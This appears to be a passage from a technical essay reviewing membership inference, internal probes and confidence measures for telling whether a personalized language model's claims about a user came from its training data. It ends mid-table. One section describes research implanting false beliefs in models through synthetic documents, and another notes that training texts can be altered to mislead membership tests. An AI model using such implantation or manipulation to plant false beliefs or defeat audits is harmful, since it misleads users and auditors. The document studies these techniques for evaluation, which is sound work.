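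A personal adapter could be easier to test than these. Membership is easier to detect when a model has made more passes over the data. In a test with fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, detection rose from 54.1% after one pass to 90.2% after three, and Deng trained the fact adapters for 20 passes. Membership is also easier to detect in smaller datasets. With adapters on a model of 1.5 billion weights, the AUC was 0.870 for 10,000 training passages and 0.724 for 250,000. Three years of one person's messages would probably be closer to 10,000 passages.

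### What the test would mean for 100 claims

Suppose Ingrid's model makes 100 claims about her, of which 60 are told and 40 are not. If the test works as well on them as it did on news passages with the Llama-2-7B adapter, it flags 17.6% of the told claims and 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 told claims | 10.6 | 49.4 |
| 40 other claims | 0.4 | 39.6 |

About 96% of the flagged claims are told, so a flag is strong evidence that a claim was told. The lack of a flag tells us very little, because 49 of the 89 unflagged claims are also told. An unflagged claim therefore has a 55% chance of being told, compared with 60% before the test. The invented claim about two children would probably be unflagged, so the test would not distinguish it from most of Ingrid's real facts.

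The odds give the same result. Before the test, the odds that a claim is told are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A flag multiplies these odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 17.6, which gives 26.4 to 1. The test would flag 59 of the 60 told claims with full fine-tuning, but only two with the best detection rate on the Enron emails.

A developer would also have to find the right cut-off. Setting it for a false-positive rate of 1% takes at least several hundred statements that are definitely not in the training data. These statements should resemble the claims under test, so random news sentences would not be suitable.

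The calculation is generous because it treats a short claim about Ingrid like a long news passage and assumes that her data contain nothing similar to the claims that were left out.

### From passages to facts

Each passage in the XSum test had 128 tokens, while "Ingrid lives in Lyon" has about five. In one of Ilić and colleagues' tests, the model's first choice of token was wrong at about half of all positions. At that rate, a 128-token passage provides about 64 shifts to measure, and the claim about Ingrid provides two or three.

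Each token position gives little evidence of whether a passage was in the training data. On Llama-2-7B with an adapter, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 56% of wrongly predicted positions in training passages and at 48% in other passages. If positions were independent, counting these upward moves would give an AUC of about 0.84 over 64 positions but only 0.58 over three. EZ-MIA also uses the size of each shift, so it does better than counting alone on long passages, but it still has little evidence to use in a short claim. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that single-token losses are too erratic to trust. Their test compares the two models over many overlapping windows of text and counts how often the fine-tuned model does better. With three-token windows, a 128-token passage allows 126 comparisons, while a five-token claim allows three.

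With so few positions, every shift may be upward, which makes N zero and the EZ score infinite. Ilić and colleagues count an infinite score as a sign of membership. None of the 2,000 longer texts they checked had one. But if each claim has three wrongly predicted tokens, and each shift is as likely to go up as down, one in eight claims absent from the training data will have an infinite score. No cut-off could then achieve a false-positive rate of 1%.

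Most of the tokens in a claim don't depend on the fact being tested. Only the last word distinguishes "Ingrid lives in Lyon" from "Ingrid lives in Nantes". Fine-tuning on Ingrid's messages may make "Ingrid lives in" more probable, which would raise both claims' scores.

The test has a more basic problem with answers the model generates by greedy decoding, which many systems use and which always outputs the most probable token. If a developer scores such an answer in the same context, every token is the model's first choice, so there are no wrongly predicted positions, P and N are both zero, and the score is undefined. Ilić and colleagues recommend treating a text with no errors as a member of the training data. That is reasonable for a long document the model didn't write, but it would classify every greedy answer as told, including "Ingrid has two children".

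A developer could avoid this by removing the question and scoring the claim alone, or by rewriting it as Ingrid might have put it. But the score depends on the wording, and the original wording may be unknown. For example, the model's output is in the third person, while Ingrid wrote "I moved to Lyon in March". Trying many wordings raises the risk of a false positive. If the developer tests 20 wordings, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and accepts the claim if any of them is flagged, the overall false-positive rate could reach about 18%.

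Lu and colleagues' test fits questions and answers better. It puts similar examples in the prompt and measures how much more probable the answer becomes. An answer from the training data should improve little, because fine-tuning has already raised its probability. The test had an AUC of 0.942 on medical questions and answers, and detected 51.8% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1% on news summaries. For Ingrid, the tester would still need the original question and answer. The test might also misclassify a confidently invented answer as training data, since that answer too has little room to become more probable.

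### Near-duplicates and the four-world audit

Suppose Ingrid writes a long message about her move, decides not to send it, and sends Tomas a slightly different version. Only the sent version is in the training data, but a test on the draft may well come out positive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied this problem by varying two things separately: whether the exact text is in the data, and whether another member of its near-duplicate family is. A near-duplicate family is a group of texts that closely resemble one another without being identical. The combinations give four "worlds":

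| | No near-duplicate in the data | Near-duplicate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact text absent** | H00 | H01 |
| **Exact text present** | H10 | H11 |

Ordinary membership tests compare H10 with H00. Comparing H01 with H00 shows whether the near-duplicates alone leave a trace, and comparing H11 with H01 shows whether the exact text adds anything to it. If a tester sets the cut-off using only texts from H00, and a share π of the absent texts have near-duplicates in the data, the real false-positive rate is

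(1 − π) · FPR(H00) + π · FPR(H01)

Liu and colleagues measured these rates on CC-News, where many outlets publish versions of the same article. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights, randomly including or leaving out each of 200 articles. For half of the copies, the training data also contained near-duplicates of those articles. They set LiRA's cut-off to give a 1% false-positive rate without near-duplicates. When near-duplicates were present, LiRA wrongly flagged 99.70% of the left-out articles as training data.

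The test now flagged nearly everything, so a flag multiplied the odds of membership by 1, down from about 62. If the same happened with Ingrid's 100 claims, the chance that a flagged claim is told would stay at 60%.

Other tests had the same weakness to different degrees. These are the shares of absent articles that each one flagged with the cut-off set for 5%:

| Test | Near-duplicates in the data? | Absent articles flagged |
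|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Yes | 99.7% |
| Loss | Yes | 88% |
| EZ-MIA | Yes | 63% |
| Loss, different model with an adapter | Yes, but less similar ones | 37% |
| Loss | No | 1.2% |

The rows come from several training runs, so they can't be strictly ranked. The last row shows that the cut-off worked well for articles without near-duplicates. On Wikipedia text, near-duplicates raised LiRA's false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

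Liu and colleagues deleted near-duplicates that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with a target article, then trained again. The loss test still wrongly flagged 92% to 99% of the articles that had less similar relatives left in the data.

A stricter cut-off also fails, because keeping false positives at 5% when the data contained near-duplicates reduced detection of articles without near-duplicates from 34% to zero. Training the shadow models with the near-duplicates works better, but only if the tester knows enough of them. The false-positive rate was 70% when the tester knew one of the eight near-duplicates and 6% when the tester knew four.

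These errors may matter less to Ingrid than to a court. Near-duplicates alone left a very clear trace (AUC 0.98), while the exact article added a weaker one (AUC 0.75). If she wants to know whether she ever told Tomas about the move, it doesn't matter which version she sent, so a flag on the draft gives the right answer to her question.

Similar versions of a text are a problem when they differ in the fact itself. If the draft gave May as the month and the sent message gave March, a test would probably flag the draft too. Chats contain many such pairs. A message from Tomas about his two children could raise the score of a similar sentence about Ingrid's children. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers who can't rule out near-duplicates give no verdict on the exact text and use outside records to settle the question.

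Counting near-duplicates as members would make the definition fit the tests better, but the tests could still be manipulated. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) changed some training texts to mislead the tests. Under one definition, a text was a member if it shared a run of seven tokens with a training text. The changes did not alter which texts were members, but the AUC of a test using a reference model fell from 0.647 to 0.089, so members usually scored lower than other texts. Few people would do this to Ingrid, but anyone who sends her messages can put text into her data.

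### The same fact in other words

Ingrid's question is about facts, so the most relevant case is a fact that appears in the training data in completely different words. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite news articles with the facts intact, and kept the eight versions of each that shared the fewest word sequences with the original. They trained a model on these paraphrases once and then tested the originals. With the cut-off set for 5%, the loss test flagged 10% of them.

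Liu and colleagues count these flags as errors because the exact articles were not in the data, but someone testing for facts would count them as correct. Counted that way, the test detected 10% of told facts with a false-positive rate of 5%, so a flag only doubles the odds that a claim was told. Of Ingrid's 100 claims, it would flag six told facts and two other claims, and miss 54 told facts. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the articles were 256 tokens long and her claims are shorter.

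Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found the same weakness with adapters. They imagine a developer who paraphrases copyrighted texts before training to hide their use. Training on paraphrases instead of the originals lowered the average AUC for tests on the original wording from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60, depending on the dataset. A test using a reference model did better on Wikipedia text, but its detection rate at 1% false positives still fell from 16.4% to 7.3%.

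The models trained on paraphrases did at least as well on questions about the content, averaging 52.8 compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals. But the base model already scored 47.8, so these scores are weak evidence of how much any of the models learned.

Personalization can have the same effect even when no one is trying to hide the training data. Suppose a developer turns Ingrid's messages into questions and answers, as Magister and colleagues did with conversations. Her exact words may then never be in the training data, so a test on her original message could miss a fact that the adapter learned well.

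Repeated training makes paraphrases easier to detect. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for several passes on another news collection, again with paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the originals. The originals now scored higher when their paraphrases were in the training data, with an AUC of 0.89. Ertan and colleagues' tests also kept AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after full fine-tuning, despite the paraphrasing. A personal adapter trained for many passes may behave more like these models than like a model trained on each text once.

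This is the best evidence that membership tests can detect facts as well as wording, but the AUC of 0.89 could reflect the article's subject more than its facts. A paraphrase of an article about a flood in Lyon shares the original's subject and names as well as its facts. The comparison was with models that had no version of the article in their data, not with models trained on a similar article with different facts. A useful test for Ingrid's case would compare a model trained on her move to Lyon with one trained on many messages about Lyon in which she never moves there.

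### Facts that were only implied

If training on one sentence can raise the score of a paraphrase, it may also raise the score of a sentence that follows from it. "Ingrid speaks French" is not in Ingrid's data, but her move to Lyon makes it more probable. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on a few examples taught models to extend such links to new people. A test that compares the fine-tuned model with the base model measures this increase, so it could wrongly flag an inferred fact as part of the training data.

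It could also flag some invented facts, because the models extended arbitrary links in the same way. If training on Ingrid's friends makes "Ingrid codes in Java" more probable, the score could rise even though nothing in the data supports the claim.

Comparing with the base model should work better for made-up details that come from the base model. If the base model already gives "two children" a high probability for any woman of Ingrid's age, and fine-tuning doesn't change that probability, the claim should get a low score. But if fine-tuning has taught the model to give specific answers about everyone, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the probability of "two children" could rise too.

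None of these membership studies tested implied facts directly. An experiment could use made-up people, each with a city and a language. The training data would state both facts for some people and only the city for the rest, and the membership test would then score the language for everyone. The scores would have to separate the stated languages from the implied ones, even when the model gets both right.

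## Finding signs of training exposure inside the model

Membership tests based on output probabilities have little data when a claim is only five tokens long. But a model computes thousands of other numbers for each token before giving it a probability, and training on a fact might leave a trace in them even if the final probability hardly changes. People rely on something similar in reality monitoring, when they judge whether a memory came from experience or imagination. Researchers have found such traces in language models, some of them strong, but most only show that a model has trained on something about a person. Ingrid needs to know whether it trained on one particular fact.

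### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To build a probe that detects whether a statement was in Ingrid's data, a developer runs the model on told statements and on others, and saves the activations at the last token of each. The developer then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is high for the told statements and low for the rest. If w·h + b comes to 2 for a new statement, the probe gives it an 88% chance of being told.

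A probe's accuracy on the statements used to train it is almost meaningless, because a probe with 2,048 weights can nearly always separate 2,000 statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out statements, which were not used to train the probe. If the statements are facts about people, every statement about the people in the test set must be held out. Otherwise, the probe could learn to classify any statement about a particular person as one the model saw in training.

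Holding out items doesn't help if the two kinds of statement also differ in some other way. For example, the wording of Deng's questions often revealed whether a fact was missing, so a probe trained on them could score well without detecting any trace of training.

### When the model learned about someone

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about when it learned something. They took 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf", so that the model's existing knowledge of them would not help. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Each stage was five passes over questions and answers about details such as a person's birth date and occupation.

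The researchers then prompted the model with a type of question absent from the fine-tuning data, such as what an alias stands for. When they averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a plane, the six points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four separate runs with different aliases and prompts gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

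Individual aliases overlapped much more than the averages did, so the researchers trained probes to tell two stages apart and tested them on held-out aliases:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First or last stage, random aliases | over 90% |
| First or last stage, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | about 80% |
| First or last stage, adapter on a model with 8 billion weights | about 85% |
| First or last stage, after 30 more passes over all the data mixed together | about 63% (random aliases) or 60% (the others) |
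| Same groups, but with all the data mixed from the start | 50% (guessing) |

Neighboring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

The direction seems mainly to track how recently the model trained on a group. Partway through the six stages, groups the model had not yet seen were at one end of the direction, the latest group was at the other, and earlier groups were in between. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the recent end, so the direction can't simply mark first exposure.

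The amount of training also affects a group's position on the line. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five moved it further toward the recent end, so its position could reflect either recent training or a lot of it. Recency also doesn't explain why some of the original order survived 30 passes over mixed data, during which the model saw every group equally often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave that question open.

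One simple explanation is that the model is more confident about what it learned recently. To test this, the researchers selected examples from two training stages that matched on several measures of confidence. They separately matched examples on measures such as activation size. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on the same number of random ones. Activations may therefore contain information about training that tests based on output probabilities miss.

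A model can also learn to report this information itself. The researchers took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this training. The researchers do not claim that models use the information when answering ordinary questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They excluded the names in between.

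They then used sparse autoencoders, as in MoRFI, to find features in the activations at the end of each name. They scored each feature by a simple difference:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of name. In the smaller model, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

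These features also affect what the model outputs. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model's chat version, the model declined to answer almost every question, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The features work partly through the attention heads that carry facts from a name to the answer. These heads attend more to known names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less to names.

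In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to known names suppress this refusal. Anthropic suggests that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong, such as when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Ingrid's name would be an extreme case, because it is connected with everything in her adapter's training data. This may be one reason Deng's adapters almost never denied a missing fact, although Deng did not look for such features.

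In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) later used these features to make models forget people. They adjusted the weights so that a name such as Stephen King activated the unknown-name features instead of the known-name ones, and the models then recalled much less about that person. Methods that only train a model not to output certain facts left the internal traces largely intact. If a developer used such a method to remove Tomas from Ingrid's adapter, a probe might still detect that the adapter had trained on data about him.

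In these experiments, "known" means that the model recalled some facts, which is not quite the same as having trained on them. A person could appear in the training data without the model being able to recall anything about them. Still, the two properties seem closely related. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction separating seen from never-seen aliases also ordered their six stages correctly.

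### One person, thousands of facts

A signal for unfamiliar names could help flag cases where the model describes someone missing from Ingrid's data, such as a friend called Marc. It wouldn't help with claims about Ingrid herself, because "Ingrid lives in Lyon" and "Ingrid has two children" contain the same familiar name. A probe for those claims would have to respond to each combination of person and fact.

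Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind in which every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, the model might learn one person's birth date in the first stage and another's in the second. The probe then had to tell in which stage the model had trained on a particular question about a person. Its accuracy was only about 60%, even though the test used the exact training questions, which the main experiments did not. The signal disappeared after further training on mixed data.

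The difference between 90% and 60% is large in practice. Suppose Ingrid's model makes the same 100 claims as before, 60 told and 40 not, and a probe is equally accurate on both kinds:

| Probe accuracy | Told claims flagged | Other claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| 60% | 36 | 16 | 69% |

Without a probe, the chance that a claim is told is already 60%.

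Even this calculation uses an accuracy figure from an experiment that did not compare told facts with untold ones. The model had trained on all the facts, and only the order differed. A fact that never appeared might be easier to detect, just as never-seen groups were clearly separate from seen ones. Researchers could test this by training a model on four of six facts about each of thousands of people and then probing for the missing two. The four facts would need to be chosen at random for each person, so that the probe couldn't succeed by learning which kinds of fact were usually missing.

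A probe developed this way would still have to work on an adapter trained on thousands of facts about one person. The parallel lines in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' runs are mildly encouraging because they suggest that a direction found in one fine-tuned model can also work in another. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to whole questions instead of names, but it tracks whether an answer is right, not whether the model was trained on the fact.

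The weak result also matters for outdated facts. If Ingrid's adapter learns about Lyon first and Grenoble months later, its activations might contain a faint sign of which came second, but an accuracy of 60% would be far too low to decide which city to name.

### Facts that a developer implants

Fine-tuned facts might also differ internally from what a model learned in its original training. If they did, a probe could at least separate Ingrid's facts from general knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a related question by implanting false facts in models. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

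They call the result a belief, and measure its depth by whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure and represents it internally like a true statement. To test the internal representation, they trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts those claims had replaced as false, with the most absurd claims the only clear exception.

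In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting that the model had learned something from synthetic documents.

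| Type of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually |
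| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

Ingrid's facts most resemble the events in the first row. They are plausible, and nothing in the base model contradicts them. A probe like this would therefore probably fail to distinguish "Ingrid has run a marathon", a false statement the model was told, from a true statement.

For the first category, the researchers chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that they had not happened. The base model already found many of these false claims plausible, so fine-tuning may have had little to change, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also did not test claims that a model had invented itself, so the results don't show whether "Ingrid has two children" would look different from a told fact.

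The implanted facts also held up well when the researchers challenged the model. In one test they warned it, "You were just finetuned on something false", and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often its answers agreed with the implanted facts. Most of the facts also survived four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Models that had received the false fact only in a prompt gave it up much more easily.

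The most absurd facts were less stable. A model trained on inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Personal facts usually don't conflict with general knowledge in this way, so warning Ingrid's model that some of its training data were wrong would probably not make it reject the marathon fact.

Some of the internal differences may come from the style of the synthetic documents. The documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact. The researchers found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a statement seemed. They think the probe was detecting this stylistic quirk, and they caution that a detectable difference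 does not show that the model disbelieves a fact.

They also repeated the stricter test without the implanted true facts, which made it easier for the probe to rely on such clues. The probe then detected more of the earlier events, but still none of the later ones.

A developer who has a language model rewrite Ingrid's messages as questions and answers could run into the same problem. The probe might learn to detect the rewriting model's style and miss facts the adapter learned from her original messages.

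Fine-tuning also made the implanted topics more prominent in the models' output, even in answers to distantly related questions. The models mentioned the implanted fact about as often when asked for something true they had recently been trained on as when asked for something false. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this effect. An adapter trained only on Ingrid's messages could show the effect strongly, which might be easy to mistake for evidence that the model can identify facts it was told.

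### Reality monitoring for language models

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, present a method named after the human ability, Computational Reality Monitoring. It tests whether a model processes a passage differently if the passage was in its training data. The researchers run the model once with the passage in its prompt and once without it, and compare the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

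LTS_ℓ = ⟨h_ℓ^c − h_ℓ^0, v_ℓ⟩

LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. h_ℓ^c is the list of activations at layer ℓ with the passage, and h_ℓ^0 is the list without it. v_ℓ is the direction along which the differences between the two lists vary most across 100 calibration passages. For example, if a layer had only two activations and they changed from (1, 2) to (3, 1), the shift would be (2, −1). If v_ℓ were (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. A simple classifier then combines the scores from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, with a few measures of how the output changed.

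Across nine models, the method had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 on WikiMIA, a standard set of Wikipedia passages for membership tests, while tests based on token probabilities reached 0.55 to 0.60. But on MIMIR, another set of passages, the new method's AUC was between 0.485 and 0.552, about the same as guessing.

WikiMIA's training passages come from pages about events before 2017, and its supposedly unseen ones from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a classifier can separate the two sets without using a language model. Their classifier looked only at which words a passage contained, and it identified 94.7% of the older passages with a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published membership test identified 43.2%. Even checking the latest date mentioned in each passage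 identified 52.3%.

| Test set | Difference between passages labeled as in and out of the training data | AUC with Computational Reality Monitoring | Result without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017 or after the start of 2023 | 0.71–0.95 | 94.7% detected at 5% false positives |
| BookMIA | Older books or books first published from 2023 | 0.84–0.97 | AUC of 0.91 |
| MIMIR (Wikipedia part) | Random split of the same source | 0.485–0.552 | Should be close to guessing |

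A model's activations contain a lot of information about what a passage discusses, so a classifier using them could easily pick up the difference in dates. The results in the table fit this explanation well, since the method works only where the dates differ.

Yu and colleagues explain the failure differently. They write that MIMIR's training passages come from the Pile, a large public text collection, while its other passages come from different sources, such as Wikipedia and patents. They say the method works only when both groups come from the same kind of source.

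Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that they built MIMIR from the Pile, taking members from its training set and non-members from its test set, separately for each source. The two groups therefore should not differ in source. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) also notes that random shuffling before the split avoids a large difference between the groups. Even if the groups did differ in source, that should have made them easier to separate.

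Yu and colleagues' checks don't rule out the effect of dates. In one check, they replaced the unseen passages with others on topics closer to those of the training passages, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06 in three models, but two passages about elections can still be six years apart. In another, they shuffled the labels and the AUC fell to about 0.5. The drop shows that the classifier was not just fitting noise, but it would have happened whether the original signal came from training or from dates. A version that used the labels to choose v_ℓ reached 0.97 to 0.98, but the test included the 100 passages used for that choice.

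The labels may be wrong for these models. Das and colleagues point out that WikiMIA suits models trained between its two dates. All nine models came out in 2024, so some of the "unseen" passages may have been in their training data. Yu and colleagues give different dates, with the unseen passages starting in February 2018, which would make this problem much worse.

MIMIR has a similar problem, so its result is not good evidence against the method either. Its labels apply to models trained on the Pile, such as the Pythia models that Duan and colleagues tested. Llama, Mistral and Qwen may well have trained on both halves of its Wikipedia passages, and if so, no method could separate them. Even on Pythia models, where the labels are right, Duan and colleagues found that common membership tests had AUCs below 0.6 for almost every type of text. It is therefore unclear whether Computational Reality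 Monitoring detects training exposure at all.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between the two groups in most recent text and image benchmarks it examined. *CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner splits for two families of open models, checked with classifiers that do not use the model. It finds that common membership tests perform worse on these splits.

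Yu and colleagues do not claim that a positive result would identify the source of any single answer, because a model may have trained on a passage and still take its answer from the copy in the prompt. The method would also require the original message, and if Ingrid has that, she already knows what she wrote.

A fair test would be relatively easy with a personal adapter because the developer controls the training data. The developer could randomly leave out half of Ingrid's messages from each week, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, then train the adapter on the rest and run the method on both halves. A classifier that uses only the words should then have an AUC of about 0.5. If the activations gave a clearly higher AUC, differences in date could not explain it.

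## Whether the model's confidence separates recall from guessing

Most confidence measures need only the model and a question, whereas tests for training exposure usually need example statements known to be in or out of the training data. Confidence measures would help Ingrid if her model recalled facts with high confidence and guessed with low confidence. Zucchet and colleagues' models were less confident about people absent from the training data than about people in it. But these measures estimate whether an answer is right, and an answer can be right without coming from the training data.

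### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers get lower probabilities, so developers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.71 here. A related method asks the model a yes/no question about its answer or its ability to answer, and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Saurav Kadavath and colleagues helped establish this approach in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

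Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong.

Simple agreement counts treat "Lyon" and "She lives in Lyon" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in *Nature* in 2024, first groups answers that mean the same thing. A language model decides whether two answers imply each other, and the formula then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

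SE = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose we ask Ingrid's model ten times where she lives, and it answers "Lyon" four times, "In Lyon" three times, "She lives in Lyon" twice and "Grenoble" once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.9 for Lyon and 0.1 for Grenoble, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30.

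If Ingrid has two children in nine of the model's answers and one child in the tenth, the semantic entropy is again 0.33. The measure detects an invention only if it varies between answers.

Developers can also train a probe to predict whether an answer will be right. It works like the exposure probes, but its training labels are "right" and "wrong" instead of "in the data" and "not in the data".

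### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

A probe's accuracy on the subject it was trained on may give a wrong idea of what it learned. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy, measured as the probability they gave to the correct option, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model received an adapter and a probe, and made its prediction before it answered.

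Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of training. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

The researchers then compared these predictions with the models' consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

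where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, its consistency is 0.79. That is the same whether its favorite option is right, with an accuracy of 0.94, or wrong, with an accuracy of 0.02.

On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But the predictions of models trained on arithmetic mostly tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine.

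Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how accurate it is on familiar kinds of question, but that on other kinds its confidence reflects only how concentrated its answers are. If Ingrid's model always says she has two children, a probe trained on public trivia would therefore probably give that answer a high score even if it is wrong. Training the probe on questions about Ingrid could help, but someone would first have to supply the right answers.

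### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change what a model gets right without a matching change in its confidence. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but on 1,000 other questions it fell from 67% to 55%. They then measured how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUCs:

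| Measure | Other questions, before fine-tuning | Other questions, after | Trained questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about its ability to answer | 0.688 | 0.519 | 0.458 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.730 | 0.541 | 0.590 |
| Agreement in meaning | – | 0.567 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.526 | 0.538 |

After fine-tuning, most confidence measures did little better than chance at separating recall from guessing, even on the questions the model had trained on. When asked whether it could answer, the model answered yes for almost every question, much as Deng's adapters almost never answered no when a fact was missing.

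Gentler training may do less damage. In a separate comparison of seven models, learning new facts lowered the AUC of the yes/no measure in six, but by less than 0.05 in five of them. One of those five was Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUC fell by 0.042 in this comparison and by 0.169 in the main experiment.

Fu and colleagues repaired the model's confidence by training it separately from the facts. They first taught the facts by correcting only the wrong part of the model's own answers, which left the AUC on other questions at 0.603. They then trained a second adapter to predict whether the model could answer a question, using copies of the model saved at several stages as it learned. This raised the AUC to 0.770, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.809.

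Over three rounds of new facts, the AUC of a confidence adapter trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining the adapter each round kept the AUC near 0.80. A developer who updates Ingrid's model every month would therefore need to retrain the adapter too, using questions about her with verified answers.

### A calibrated model that can't name its sources

Even a good confidence measure may rank Ingrid's facts in an unhelpful order. The confidence figures in this table are invented:

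| Claim | Where it came from | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid lives in Lyon | Told in dozens of messages | Yes | 0.95 |
| Ingrid speaks French | Inferred | Yes | 0.92 |
| Ingrid has run a marathon | Told | No | 0.90 |
| Ingrid has two children | Invented | No | 0.70 |
| Her cousin's birthday is June 3 | Told once | Yes | 0.30 |

No cut-off separates the told claims from the others. Any cut-off low enough to accept the cousin's birthday also accepts the two children.

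Better calibration wouldn't solve this. Suppose another version of the model makes 100 claims about Ingrid, of which 60 are told, and gives each a confidence of either 90% or 50%. These numbers are invented too:

| Confidence | Told and true | Told but false | Not told but true | Not told and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
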